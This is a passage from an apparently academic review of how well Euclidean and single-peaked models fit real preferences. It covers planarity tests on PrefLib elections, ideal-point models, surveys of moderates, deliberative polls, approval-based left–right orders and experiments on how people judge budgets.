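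Their program first looks for a proof that the profile is not planar. It takes each group of candidates, deletes the others from the ballots and counts the different rankings that remain. For example, five candidates on a plane allow at most 46 rankings, so if the ballots contain 47 different rankings of any five candidates, no placement of those candidates works. The program also checks the rankings of each group of four candidates against the largest possible sets of rankings that four candidates on a plane allow. There are only three such sets, up to renaming the candidates. If the voters' rankings of any four candidates do not all fit within one of these sets, the profile is not planar.

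If neither check succeeds, the program tries to prove that the profile is planar. It places the candidates at random points on the plane, lists every ranking that a voter somewhere on the plane could have, and checks whether all the profile's rankings are on the list, renaming the candidates if necessary. If they are not, it tries another placement. After an hour without success, it reports "unknown".

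Completely random placements rarely work, so the program narrows the search by checking which candidates come last on the ballots. For a voter anywhere on the plane, the farthest candidate is at a corner of a rubber band stretched around all the candidates, so only candidates at the corners can come last. If five different candidates each come last on at least one ballot, the program tries only placements with at least five corners.

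Escoffier and colleagues checked this part of the method on profiles they generated from points on a plane. It recognised at least 97 per cent of them as planar with seven candidates and up to ten voters, but only 21 per cent with nine candidates and eight voters. A result of "unknown" for a profile of that size is therefore only weak evidence against a planar fit.

### Most PrefLib profiles are not planar

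Escoffier and colleagues ran the program on all 7,741 PrefLib profiles made up of complete rankings without ties. Dvořák and colleagues later added faster tests and reduced the number of undecided profiles from 343 to 60.

| Result | Escoffier and colleagues | Dvořák and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles tested | 7,741 | 7,743 |
| Proven not planar | 91.5% | 94.3% |
| Proven planar | about 4% | 4.9% |
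| Undecided | 4.5% | 0.8% |

The newer tests settled 283 profiles, of which 71 are planar and 212 are not. Some profiles that look simple remain undecided, including one with only three voters and twelve candidates.

The most useful of the new tests looks for a pattern of three voters and eight candidates, which Bogomolnaia and Laslier discovered. All three voters rank the same candidate, c, fifth, and for every combination of one, two or three of these voters, there is a candidate whom exactly those voters prefer to c. If the voters and candidates were points on a plane, a circle centred on each voter and passing through c would contain the candidates that voter prefers to c. Each of the seven combinations would therefore need its own region, and the area outside all the circles would be an eighth. But three circles that pass through a common point divide the plane into at most seven regions,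 so no placement of the voters and candidates is possible.

This test alone settled 6,914 profiles, with a median time of about five milliseconds. Three ballots are therefore enough to rule out a fit to the plane in the great majority of non-planar profiles. As with a single axis, we can infer little from a failed test about how most voters think.

Another fast test uses voters who are alone in preferring some candidate to another. In a planar fit, such a voter must be on the outer edge of the electorate, because a straight line separates them from everyone else. If two of these voters are the only people who share some other preference, they must be neighbours on that edge. A voter can have at most two neighbours on the edge, so if the rankings require three, no planar fit exists. This test ruled out a planar fit for 7,128 profiles.

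The overall percentages are weak evidence about politics, because more than half the profiles (3,979) come from a single collection of sports rankings. In the dataset of fighter rankings, where the order barely changes from week to week, 56 of 96 profiles are planar.

Most of the planar profiles that Escoffier and colleagues found are also too small to be informative. Every profile with at most three candidates or at most two voters is planar, and so is every profile with three voters and at most seven candidates. The results below, for five to eight candidates, exclude these cases.

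| Candidates | Non-trivial profiles | Proven planar |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 | 18 | 3 |
| 7 | 22 | 5 |
| 8 | 27 | 1 |

Some of these 19 successes could be due to chance. Escoffier and colleagues generated 10,000 random profiles of each size and found that the proportion of planar ones drops abruptly as voters are added. With six candidates, nearly all random profiles are planar below five voters and hardly any are above seven. With eight candidates, the same drop occurs between four and six voters. A planar profile with six candidates is therefore little evidence of structure if it has four voters, but would be strong evidence if it had forty.

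### How many voters fit one placement

Escoffier and colleagues also asked how many voters a single placement could fit in profiles that do not fit completely. Their program adds rankings from most to least common for as long as it can prove that the collection is planar. The results are lower bounds, because another selection of rankings might cover more voters.

| Candidates | Average share of voters who fit | Largest share of all possible rankings that a placement allows |
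|---|---|---|
| 5 | at least 87% | 38% |
| 6 | at least 59% | 14% |
| 7 | at least 60% | 4% |
| 8 | at least 42% | 0.9% |

The last column shows roughly what to expect if a large electorate voted at random, and the real ballots fit much better. Escoffier and colleagues note that their percentages are of the same order as the two-axis results for Dublin, although those results come from different elections and use a looser rule.

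In small profiles, a high percentage can arise by chance. Four random rankings of eight candidates are nearly always planar, so in a profile with ten voters about 40 per cent would fit one placement even if everyone voted at random. Popular rankings also raise the percentage. If a third of the voters submit identical ballots, a placement that fits that one ranking already fits a third of the electorate.

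The average of 87 per cent for five candidates is high largely because ten profiles fit completely. If the averages cover the same profiles as the table of non-trivial cases, the other three profiles average only about 44 per cent. By the same calculation, the profiles not proven planar average about 51, 48 and 40 per cent for six, seven and eight candidates. Much of the apparent decline from 87 to 42 per cent would then come from the falling number of perfect fits. When a profile does not fit completely, one placement typically accounts for about half the voters, regardless of the number of candidates.

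### Models that allow for error

Psychologists and political scientists seldom require an exact fit. In multidimensional unfolding, the researcher chooses the number of dimensions, usually two, and a program places people and items so that the order of each person's distances to the items matches that person's ranking as closely as possible. The program always produces a picture, even when the profile is far from planar, along with a measure of the remaining error.

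The arrangement of points with the smallest error can be worthless. If the program puts all the candidates on a circle and all the voters very near its centre, every voter is almost equally far from every candidate, so the measured error is tiny whatever the rankings are. Statisticians call such solutions degenerate. Peters points out that if voters exactly at the centre could break ties as they liked, every profile would count as planar. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) recommends one remedy for rankings, which is to penalise solutions in which the distances vary too little.

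*Unfolding-Model-Based Visualization* (2020) reports that unfolding often produces degenerate solutions in practice, but it also includes an informative picture made by unfolding senators' votes on bills. Most of the senators' ideal points lie close to a line from the most liberal to the most conservative.

Political scientists more often analyse such votes with a probability model. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) describes a standard version. Each legislator has an ideal point θ on a line, and each bill has two positions, y for the outcome if it passes and n for the outcome if it fails. The legislator's satisfaction with an outcome falls with the square of its distance from θ, so the advantage of voting yes is

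(θ − n)² − (θ − y)² = 2(y − n)(θ − (y + n)/2).

The model then adds a random error. If y is 1 and n is 0, then in the usual logistic form a legislator at 0.5 votes yes half the time, one at 1 votes yes 73 per cent of the time, and one at 0 votes yes 27 per cent of the time. The model estimates legislators' ideal points and each bill's dividing line from which legislators tend to vote alike. Test designers use a model with the same mathematical form to estimate students' ability from right and wrong answers.

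No single vote can contradict a model of this kind, because random error can account for any unexpected vote. Researchers therefore have to judge the model by how well it predicts votes and whether another model predicts them better. *Parapolitics and Roll-Call Voting in Colombia* (2025), for instance, considers both a Euclidean model and one that places legislators on a circle, where the two extremes can be neighbours.

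Similar models exist for rankings. According to *Latent Position Network Models* (2023), Gormley and Murphy applied one to the 2002 Irish elections, from which the Dublin ballots come. Their model combines positions in space with the Plackett–Luce model, in which a voter fills in the ballot from the top and each remaining candidate has some probability of coming next. Candidates nearer the voter are more likely to come next, but a distant one still can. The model can therefore describe an electorate in which almost no ballot ranks the candidates exactly by distance.

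Researchers disagree about how well spatial models do by this more lenient standard. *Probabilistic Models of Profiles for Voting by Evaluation* (2024) quotes earlier work that found a spatial model describes observed rankings "much more accurately" than other models. Zeitlin and Coupette (2025), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, cite a growing number of studies in which low-dimensional Euclidean models fit poorly, even in politics. Both findings can be correct, since a model can be more accurate than the others and still misdescribe many voters.

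Adding dimensions reduces the error but also makes a good fit less informative, and using a different distance does not avoid this. Zeitlin and Coupette proved that the number of dimensions known to guarantee a Euclidean fit also guarantees a fit under every other l_p distance. With few dimensions, some error is usually unavoidable. In *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022) showed that in some settings almost no profile has an exact Euclidean fit, and calculated a minimum for the average error. They conclude that approximating arbitrary rankings closely can require a number of dimensions that is a substantial fraction of the number of people or items. This matters for recommender systems, which often represent users and products as points in space.

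### A map of elections

Another way to assess the Euclidean model is to compare real elections with simulated Euclidean ones. In *Drawing a Map of Elections*, Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025) developed a way to map elections as points, with similar elections close together. In a Euclidean fit, the points are instead voters and candidates within a single election.

Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2025), in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, used this method to map a large part of PrefLib, with at most ten elections from each dataset. They summarised every election by three scores:

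- Agreement is the average majority margin over all pairs of candidates, as a share of the voters.
- Polarization measures how much better two representative ballots describe the voters than one does.
- Diversity measures how far voters are from the nearest representative ballot, averaged over sets of one to five representatives.

The distance between two elections is the straight-line distance between their scores. On the resulting map, most PrefLib elections lie between simulated Euclidean elections with two to ten dimensions, simulated Mallows elections and simulated urn elections. Political elections and opinion surveys occupy roughly the same area, while sports results are closer to unanimity. No election comes near the extreme in which two equal camps hold opposite rankings. Some real elections lie in an area that contains no simulated ones.

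This resemblance is much weaker evidence than a fit, because three scores cannot show whether any placement accounts for the individual rankings. The scores can even be similar for a profile with a majority cycle and a single-peaked one:

| Profile | Agreement | Polarization | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc, bca, cab (Condorcet's cycle) | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| abc, bac, cba (single-peaked) | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

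The distance between these profiles is 0.09. A PrefLib election about T-shirts is also 0.09 from the closest simulated election, which comes from a three-dimensional Euclidean model.

The nearest simulated election is also a poor guide to why people vote as they do. For Dublin North, it comes from the urn model, in which voters copy one another and have no positions in space. For eight of the ten American Psychological Association elections, it comes from the three-dimensional Euclidean model. But these elections have only five candidates, and a Euclidean model with four dimensions could represent any set of ballots over five candidates.

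Faliszewski and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion, which the map does support. They recommend these three models, with suitable settings, to researchers who need realistic artificial elections for testing voting rules and algorithms. These elections need to resemble real ones in the relevant respects, whether or not real voters rank candidates by distance.

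## Opinion surveys and the reasons people depart from a single line

Ballots can show that a ranking doesn't fit an axis but seldom show why. Surveys can reveal more about the reasons, because researchers choose which alternatives to ask about and can question the same people before and after they learn more.

### Double-peaked preferences

Suppose a city with a crime problem has three options, which from left to right are more social programmes, the current policy and more policing. A resident who thinks the current policy is failing might prefer either change to keeping it. These preferences are double-peaked, because they fall in the middle of the axis and rise again on the other side.

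In specially designed national surveys, many Americans preferred both a liberal and a conservative policy to the moderate status quo because they wanted the government to do something. This pattern arose on issues where people thought current policy handled a problem poorly and there were credible liberal and conservative alternatives. It was less common where people disagreed about the goal, and more common after outside events made the public more worried about the problem.

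A minority that ranks the middle option last can decide whether that option wins. Suppose that 35 per cent of residents rank social programmes first, the current policy second and policing last, and another 35 per cent rank them in the reverse order. If the remaining 30 per cent like the current policy best, it beats each of the others by 65 to 35. If they like it least, it loses to each of them by the same margin.

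Double-peaked preferences don't always cause majority cycles. If everyone ranks the current policy last, their rankings are single-peaked on a different axis, with the current policy at one end. Cycles can arise when only some people are double-peaked. Suppose a third of the residents rank programmes first, then the current policy, then policing; another third rank the current policy first, then policing, then programmes; and the last third rank policing first, then programmes, then the current policy. Majority preferences then form Condorcet's cycle, although only the last group is double-peaked.

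### Opinions on many issues and a single scale

Most opinion surveys ask for a yes or no on many issues instead of a ranking. Political scientists then check whether a single liberal–conservative dimension explains each person's answers. Many people give a mix of liberal and conservative answers. In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) tried to find out why. Some of these people may hold moderate views on most issues. Others may have real opinions that the dimension doesn't explain, such as liberal views on wages and conservative ones on abortion. A few may not be paying attention to the survey.

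The pattern of answers can help distinguish these cases. Suppose a survey has three questions, and the conservative answer is least popular on the first and most popular on the third. If L is a liberal answer and C a conservative one, people whose views lie exactly on one dimension can only answer LLL, LLC, LCC or CCC. A moderate gives the conservative answer where it is more popular and the liberal answer elsewhere. Someone who answers CLL is conservative only on the question where the fewest others are, which a single dimension cannot explain.

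The model assigns probabilities to answers because real answers contain errors. For people who fit the dimension, it has the same form as the standard model of legislators' votes, so the chance of a conservative answer depends on which side of the question's dividing point a person is on, and how far from it. People with idiosyncratic views all have the same chance of giving a conservative answer to a given question, but that chance can differ between questions. Inattentive people are equally likely to give either answer to every question. The program estimates all these values together and calculates how likely each respondent is to belong to each group.

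Fowler and colleagues applied the model to 285,485 responses to a large American election survey from 2010 to 2018. They estimated that one dimension best described the views of 72.8 per cent of respondents, while 20.7 per cent had idiosyncratic views and 6.5 per cent were inattentive. The one-dimensional share ranged from 62 to 82 per cent across surveys. In the idiosyncratic group, 85 per cent wanted to ban late-term abortion, but only 19 per cent opposed raising the minimum wage. This group shrank when the model allowed two dimensions, so some of its members had views with a recognisable structure.

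Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a critique also called *Moderates*, argue that the model greatly overstates how many people fit the dimension. The model lets people on the dimension be anywhere along a line, but it gives everyone in the idiosyncratic group the same set of response probabilities. If some people are liberal on economic issues and conservative on social ones, and others are the opposite, that set can represent only one of these groups. The model then tends to place the other group on the line, usually near the middle, and count its members as moderates.

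Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 5,000 people whose views in 15 policy areas were unrelated to one another, alongside others whose views depended partly or wholly on ideology. The model placed three quarters of the 5,000 on the single dimension. Broockman and Lauderdale also created artificial surveys that kept the correlations between real answers but generated every respondent in the same way. The model put about as many people on the dimension in these surveys as in the real ones. The 73 per cent figure therefore does not measure how many people think along one line.

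Other methods give much lower figures. Broockman and Lauderdale cite one estimate that a single dimension explains about 30 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and another that it explains about 25 per cent of the variation that is stable over time. These figures measure something different from the 73 per cent, so they don't directly contradict it. A single line can describe a person's answers better than the model's two alternatives do and still leave most of those answers unexplained.

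The dispute affects what "moderate" means. A yes-or-no question cannot identify a moderate view, because people close to the dividing point give the same answer as people far from it on the same side. When surveys offered a range of policies on each issue, only 18 per cent of voters on a typical issue chose a policy more moderate than both parties' positions. Strength In Numbers (2026) reports a related finding by Blue Rose Research, which asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal political party and sorted the answers with a language model. Most self-described moderates wanted a left-wing, right-wing, affordability-focused or anti-system party rather than a centrist one. But self-described moderates are not always the people Fowler and colleagues classify as moderate.

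Even a perfect fit to such a scale would not show that preferences are single-peaked. Single-peakedness is about how a person ranks the alternatives in one decision, whereas the scale is about whether their views on one issue predict their views on others. Someone who wants a high minimum wage and a ban on abortion fits the liberal–conservative scale poorly but may still have single-peaked preferences over wage levels. A council choosing a budget needs its members to have single-peaked preferences over budgets, whether or not those preferences predict their views on policing.

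Researchers can also misread double-peaked preferences in issue surveys. In one survey, respondents said whether they supported abolishing the minimum wage and whether they supported raising it to $15 an hour. Those whom the model classified as moderate were the most likely to reject both changes, which supports the claim that at least some of them hold centrist views. Fowler and colleagues call it incoherent to support both, and expected inattentive respondents to do so most often. But someone who preferred each change to the current minimum wage would truthfully support both. Although such preferences may be rare for the minimum wage, people with double-peaked preferences answered this way about other problems.

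### Whether discussion brings people closer to one axis

Discussion might make people's preferences more single-peaked if it helps them see a decision in the same terms. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with data from nine Deliberative Polls. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and invite its members to spend a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning competing experts. The participants then answer the original questions again.

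The measure is the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single axis, which equals 100 per cent minus the voter-deletion distance as a percentage of the group. Because the axis is chosen to fit the data, the share when there are no ties is always at least 67 per cent with three alternatives, 33 per cent with four and 13 per cent with five.

List and colleagues examined 13 issues and grouped them by how much public attention they had received beforehand.

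| Prior attention | Issues | Alternatives | Average fit before | Average fit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Six on electricity policy in Texas, one on sharing tax revenue between towns around New Haven | 4 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate | Three on the goals of electricity policy in Texas | 4 or 5 | 31% | 42% |
| High | New Haven's airport, Australia's head of state, the British monarchy | 3 | 75% | 74% |

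The fit rose by an average of 10 percentage points over the 13 issues. Nine of the changes were larger than chance would explain, according to a rough statistical test. The largest was on revenue sharing, where the fit rose from 52 to 80 per cent. The alternatives had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. In Australia, the fit fell from 83 to 78 per cent.

The fit to a single line improved more among participants who knew more at the end of the weekend. List and colleagues divided each group by its members' scores on factual questions asked after the weekend. The fit rose by an average of 15 points among the better informed and 5 among the rest. On the three issues that had already received much attention, it rose by 8 points among the better informed and fell by 11 among the others. On two of these issues, the best axis for the less informed changed over the weekend,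 but many of them kept rankings that fitted the old one.

Discussion seems to have caused much of the change. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed revenue sharing first. In each group, the fit on revenue sharing rose largely or entirely while that group was discussing it, not while people were reading the briefing papers at home.

One objection is that discussion may just make people agree, since a unanimous group is always single-peaked. List and colleagues reply that agreement about the best alternative rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. But their measure counts only first choices, so it would miss growing agreement about the worst alternative. If everyone ranked the same one of four alternatives last, at least two thirds would fit the same axis, however they ranked the other three.

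The Texas results suggest that something like this may have happened. In five of the polls, participants ranked essentially the same four policies: conservation, renewable energy, fossil fuels and buying electricity from elsewhere. After discussion, three different axes fitted best across the five polls. On some of them, fossil fuels and bought-in electricity were at opposite ends with the two greener policies between them, which is hard to interpret as a scale from environmental to economic benefits. On all seven issues that had received little attention, the two alternatives with the fewest first choices were at the ends of the axis. One would expect this if people had learned which options they disliked, even without agreeing on what the choice was about. Revenue sharing is a more convincing case, because its best axis matches the obvious order of the alternatives.

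Another objection is that participants may copy ready-made rankings from politicians or experts. List and colleagues answer that the rise was greatest among those who had learned the most. This makes thoughtless copying less likely but doesn't rule it out, since people who remember facts well may also remember where experts stand.

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, question the theory behind the result, which holds that people can disagree about what to do while agreeing on the dimension that matters, such as cost against the environment. They argue that this requires people to accept the same two values as the relevant ones, regard them as opposites, and agree about what each policy would achieve. Suppose coal is cheap and dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind power is the cleanest and most expensive. Cost and cleanliness then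 both give the axis coal, gas, wind. If wind becomes cheaper than gas, someone who cares only about cost will rank coal first, wind second and gas last, which is not single-peaked on that axis.

For preferences to be single-peaked, people must also rank the alternatives consistently by the dimension they have agreed on. Jonathan Aldred gives the counterexample of a person who likes very short and very long hair but dislikes medium-length hair. Ottonelli and Porello reply that this person is judging how young or stylish the hair looks, not its length. This may explain the preference, but the person's ranking of hair lengths still has two peaks.

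Simulations suggest that discussion can also do harm. In Rafiee Rad and Roy's *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021), discussion tended to bring preferences closer to a version of single-peakedness that allows ties for first place. But when the simulated participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, it tended to create inconsistent group preferences instead of removing them. The Deliberative Polls could not show discussion removing the most serious majority cycles, those that leave no Condorcet winner, because every issue had a Condorcet winner before discussion began.

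### Recovering a left–right order from approvals

The share of people who fit an axis also depends on the kind of ballot. Under approval voting, voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, without ranking them. An approval ballot fits an axis if the approved candidates are next to one another on it. *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (Delemazure, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses data from an online experiment that ran alongside the French presidential elections of 2017 and 2022. The 2017 data contain 20,076 approval ballots and 5,796 rankings of the 11 candidates. The best axis for the approval ballots fitted more than 60 per cent of voters, whereas the best axis for the rankings fitted fewer than 4 per cent.

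Approval ballots are easier to fit to an axis than rankings, because voters don't have to order the candidates they approve of or the ones they reject. Anyone who approves of only one candidate fits every axis. A voter who approves of more fits only if those candidates are consecutive on the axis. With 11 candidates, this is true of only 10 of the 55 possible pairs and 9 of the 165 possible groups of three.

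The method of choosing the axis matters too. The simplest method picks the axis that fits the most ballots perfectly, regardless of how badly the other ballots fit. Another, the forbidden-triples method, picks the axis with the fewest cases in which a voter approves of two candidates but not of a candidate between them. A similar method exists for rankings. Delemazure and colleagues compared the resulting axes with the left-to-right orders used by seven French polling companies, counting how many swaps of neighbouring candidates would turn one order into the other.

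| Ballots | Method | Average swaps from the pollsters' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Most perfect fits | 7.7 |
| Approvals | Forbidden triples | 3.7 |
| Rankings | Most perfect fits | 24.0 |
| Rankings | Forbidden triples | 5.7 |

The greatest possible distance is 27 swaps, and a randomly chosen order would be about 22 away. The axis that fits the most rankings is therefore useless as a guide to the political spectrum, with the far-right National Front at one end and the centre-right Republicans at the other. Yet the forbidden-triples method finds a sensible left–right order in the same rankings. An electorate can have a clear left–right structure even when almost no ballot fits an axis perfectly, so the very low share of perfect fits in the Dublin elections doesn't show that those voters lacked such a structure.

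The recovered orders are least reliable for minor candidates. All the methods tend to place candidates with few approvals at the ends of the axis, whatever their politics, because an unpopular candidate in the middle would create gaps in many ballots. The participants were also volunteers in an online experiment, although the researchers weighted their answers to match the official results.

Delemazure and colleagues also ordered the nine justices of the United States Supreme Court for 65 terms between 1946 and 2021, treating each written opinion as a ballot approving the justices who joined it. The orders from the forbidden-triples method were on average 3.4 swaps from those given by the Martin–Quinn scores, the standard measure of the justices' ideology, compared with about 14 swaps for two unrelated orders. Both methods put the same justice at the median in 66 per cent of terms. Since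 both rely on how the same justices decided the same cases, their agreement shows that the order depends little on the method, but doesn't prove that ideology produced it.

### Why people depart from a single line

The dislike of half-measures has the most direct evidence, because the surveys on double-peaked preferences asked respondents to compare the moderate policy with an alternative on each side of it. If a respondent prefers both alternatives to the moderate policy, it follows without further assumptions that their preferences are not single-peaked on that axis.

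There is also good evidence that people judge politics on several issues at once. Many Americans hold liberal views on some issues and conservative views on others. Even Fowler and colleagues, who give the highest estimate for a single dimension, found more structure when they allowed two dimensions. In an election, a voter might put a party first for its economic policy and rank the other parties by their positions on abortion. These surveys asked about policies, so applying their results to rankings of candidates is an inference.

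Some qualities, such as competence and honesty, appeal to voters whatever their politics. A conservative who thinks the centrist candidate is incompetent may rank the liberal second. Fowler and colleagues compared House elections in which only the Democrat had held office before with those in which only the Republican had. Support for the Democrat was higher when the Democrat was the experienced candidate, and the difference was 7 to 8 percentage points larger among moderates and people with idiosyncratic views than among liberals. In the Niskanen Center's *Moderate voters matter* (2023), Fowler explains that moderates are nearly indifferent between the parties on policy, so they can give more weight to competence and experience. The comparison is direct evidence that such qualities affect votes, but it doesn't show how often they make rankings depart from a single line, because any ranking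 of two candidates fits one.

Voters may also disagree about where the candidates stand, as even professionals do. In 2017, five of the seven French polling companies placed the small party Résistons between the centrist En Marche and the Republicans, while the other two put it at the far right-hand end. Delemazure and colleagues simulated voters who ranked seven candidates by distance along a line but slightly misjudged each candidate's position. The axis that fitted the most rankings was typically 7 or 8 swaps from the true one, about as far away as a random order. Small errors like these could explain much of the misfit in real rankings, but the simulation doesn't show how large they are among real voters.

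The evidence for party and group loyalty is less direct. A loyal supporter may rank two candidates from the same party first and second, even if a rival stands between them on the axis. Broockman and Lauderdale point to an old argument by the political scientist Philip Converse that sympathy or hostility towards a social group, such as Black Americans, can shape a person's views on some issues but not others. They simulated such voters to test the model, so the results don't show how common such voters are. Loyalty can also improve the fit if supporters copy the rankings of party leaders who think along one line.

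Some respondents answer carelessly, but how many is uncertain. The estimate that 6.5 per cent are inattentive comes from the disputed model, and the model's estimate fell below 1 per cent in a survey with 133 questions. None of these studies measured strategic answers. Respondents have little reason to misreport their views in an anonymous survey, but a voter in a real election might rank a strong rival of their favourite candidate last to hurt the rival's chances, even if the rival is in the middle of the axis.

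## Experiments on how people judge budgets that differ from their ideal

Ballots and opinion surveys seldom reveal a voter's ideal point, so researchers have to infer it from the same answers they use to test a model. With budgets, they can ask for the ideal directly. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) asked people in Israel how they would divide a budget among a few items, then had them choose between pairs of other budgets. A program built the pairs from each person's ideal to test a particular theory of how people judge non-ideal budgets.

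### The polls and the pass mark

Most of the polls were about dividing the national budget among ministries such as defence, education and health. Others were about a city's budget. Participants came from an internet panel meant to represent Israeli voters. They entered their ideal budget in multiples of 5 per cent and then usually compared ten or twelve pairs of budgets. Some of these pairs were attention checks that included the participant's own ideal, and the researchers excluded anyone who chose the other budget.

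The study reports 82 polls with 3,408 participations (someone who took two polls counts twice), of which 1,778 passed the attention checks. An appendix table gives larger totals of 5,162 and 3,239. Depending on which figures are right, the checks removed between 37 and 48 per cent of participations. Most polls had 30 to 90 people after exclusions, so many of the percentages below are uncertain by 10 points or more in either direction. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

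In most tests, a participant counted as consistent with a theory if at least nine of their ten answers agreed with it. Someone answering at random would pass about 1 per cent of the time. But someone who follows the theory and makes a mistake on one question in ten, on average, would pass only 74 per cent of the time.

### Five models in head-to-head tests

Amster and colleagues compared l_1, l_2 and Leontief utility with two models that statisticians use to compare distributions. Under the Kullback–Leibler (KL) model, a person with ideal shares p₁, p₂, … gives a budget with shares q₁, q₂, … the utility

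−(p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …).

Each further cut to an item is worse than the previous one, and giving a wanted item nothing is infinitely bad. The cosine model treats the ideal and actual budgets as arrows and measures the angle between them. In the earlier example with an ideal of (50, 30, 20), both models predict the same choice as l_2.

For each pair of models, the program looked for two budgets on which the models disagreed most. For example, if a participant's ideal is (40, 30, 30), the alternatives (55, 35, 10) and (20, 15, 65) are at l_1 distances of 40 and 70, so l_1 favours the first. But the first gives the last item only a third of its ideal amount, while the second gives every item at least half, so Leontief utility favours the second.

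The main polls had four items and ten pairs. The table shows how many participants made at least nine choices in line with one of the two models.

| Models compared | Followed the first | Followed the second | Followed neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL and Leontief | 59% (46–70) | 5% | 37% |
| KL and l_2 | 35% (24–48) | 3% | 62% |
| KL and l_1 | 26% (17–38) | 3% | 71% |
| l_2 and l_1 | 47% (35–59) | 3% | 50% |
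| l_2 and Leontief | 53% (41–65) | 13% | 34% |
| l_1 and Leontief | 43% (32–54) | 7% | 50% |
| Cosine and KL | 25% (16–37) | 19% | 56% |
| Cosine and l_2 | 39% (28–51) | 22% | 39% |
| Cosine and l_1 | 53% (41–65) | 14% | 33% |
| Cosine and Leontief | 48% (36–61) | 15% | 37% |

The low figures are more informative than the high ones. People who judge budgets by l_1 will choose the option that l_1 favours, whichever model it is compared with. Many theoretical papers assume that voters judge budgets this way, but only 3 per cent of participants chose l_1's options over l_2's, and the interval's upper bound was 11 per cent. The 59 per cent who chose KL's options over Leontief's need not have been using KL, because any other rule that disagrees with Leontief on the same pairs would lead to the same choices.

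In their least successful comparisons, the cosine model described 25 per cent of participants and KL described 19 per cent. Each of the other three models described 5 per cent or less. Therefore, no model describes most people, although KL and cosine do better than the models that theorists usually assume.

Many participants may have seen little difference between the options. In three-item polls that compared two of the KL, l_1 and l_2 models, at most 3 of 31 people consistently followed either model. The program could not find three-item budgets on which these models clearly disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average disagreement was below 0.1 with three items, about 0.14 with four and about 0.17 with five.

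The researchers also tried not counting a choice against a model when the options were almost equally far from the ideal. With a tolerance of 15 per cent, the share of participants who followed one of the two models perfectly rose only from 42 to 45 per cent. A tolerance of 20 per cent improved the fit of l_2 in particular but still left most of the inconsistency unexplained. This adjustment does not cover ordinary slips, such as misreading a number, which can happen even when the options are far apart.

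### Star-shaped, single-peaked and peak-linear answers

Since no specific formula worked well, Amster and colleagues tested three broader properties:

- Preferences are star-shaped if a budget always improves as it moves straight towards the ideal.
- They are multi-dimensional single-peaked if they follow the bounding-box rule, so that a budget lying between the ideal and another budget on every item is always the better of the two.
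- They are peak-linear if the order of two budgets stays the same when both move the same fraction of the way towards the ideal.

The results for three-item national budgets were much more positive.

| Property | Answers that fitted | Participants with at least 90% of answers fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Star-shaped | 89% | 75% (65–83) |
| Multi-dimensional single-peaked | 94% | 91% (83–95) |
| Peak-linear | 81% | 60% (49–70) |

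According to the paper's introduction, almost 90 per cent of participants answered consistently with star-shaped or single-peaked preferences, and almost 80 per cent with peak-linear ones. For star-shaped and peak-linear preferences, these figures match the share of consistent answers, and the share of consistent participants is considerably lower.

More people passed the single-peaked test than the star-shaped test, although every single-peaked preference is also star-shaped. The difference must come from the questions or from chance differences between the samples. Amster and colleagues point out that some of the star-shaped pairs were almost identical. For example, a participant with an ideal of (35, 35, 30) might have to choose between (30, 45, 25) and (31, 43, 26). When the better option was a tenth of the way from the other budget to the ideal, 77 per cent of answers were correct, compared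 with 85 to 93 per cent for larger moves. The single-peaked pairs tended to differ more.

Both tests are easy to pass for anyone who understands the task. In a typical single-peaked question, a participant with an ideal of (40, 30, 30) chose between (5, 55, 40) and (10, 50, 40). The only difference is that the second budget moves five points from an overfunded item to an underfunded one, so the participant faces no trade-off. The attention checks were an extreme version of the same question, because a person's ideal is closer than any alternative on every item. The researchers excluded people who failed these checks, which removed many of those most likely to fail the main test.

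A pass also gives little information about most of the choices voters face. Star-shapedness compares only budgets on the same straight line from the ideal, and two budgets drawn at random are almost never on such a line. The single-peaked condition covers more pairs but, as in the (50, 30, 20) example, it can still allow any ordering of the alternatives. The high pass rates are useful evidence that people's stated ideals mean something and that they prefer clear improvements, but they do not show how people weigh underfunding one item against overfunding another.

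The peak-linear test does involve trade-offs. Participants compared three extreme budgets, (80, 10, 10), (10, 80, 10) and (10, 10, 80), two at a time. They then made the same comparisons with budgets a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from their ideal to each extreme. Their answers matched their choices between the extremes 74 per cent of the time at a quarter of the way, 83 per cent at half and 85 per cent at three quarters. Random answers would match half the time. The lower rate near the ideal again suggests that people are less reliable when the options are similar.

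But a participant could pass this test without measuring any distances. If they always pick the budget that gives most to education, and look at defence when education is tied, the order will be the same at every stage. The test can also miss preferences that violate peak-linearity. The KL model is not peak-linear in general, but a person with KL preferences and an ideal of (40, 30, 30), the most common ideal in the study, would never reverse an order in these questions.

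The same poll also tested whether people's choices were consistent. It included four sets of three budgets, and in each set a participant could contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Of the 77 participants, 69 (90 per cent, with an interval of 81 to 95) avoided such a cycle in all four sets. About 32 per cent would do so by answering at random.

### Increases and cuts, and one item against another

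All the l_p distances are symmetric in two ways. They count ten points too many on an item the same as ten points too few, which Amster and colleagues call sign symmetry. They also count a ten-point error on defence the same as a ten-point error on health, which is called issue symmetry.

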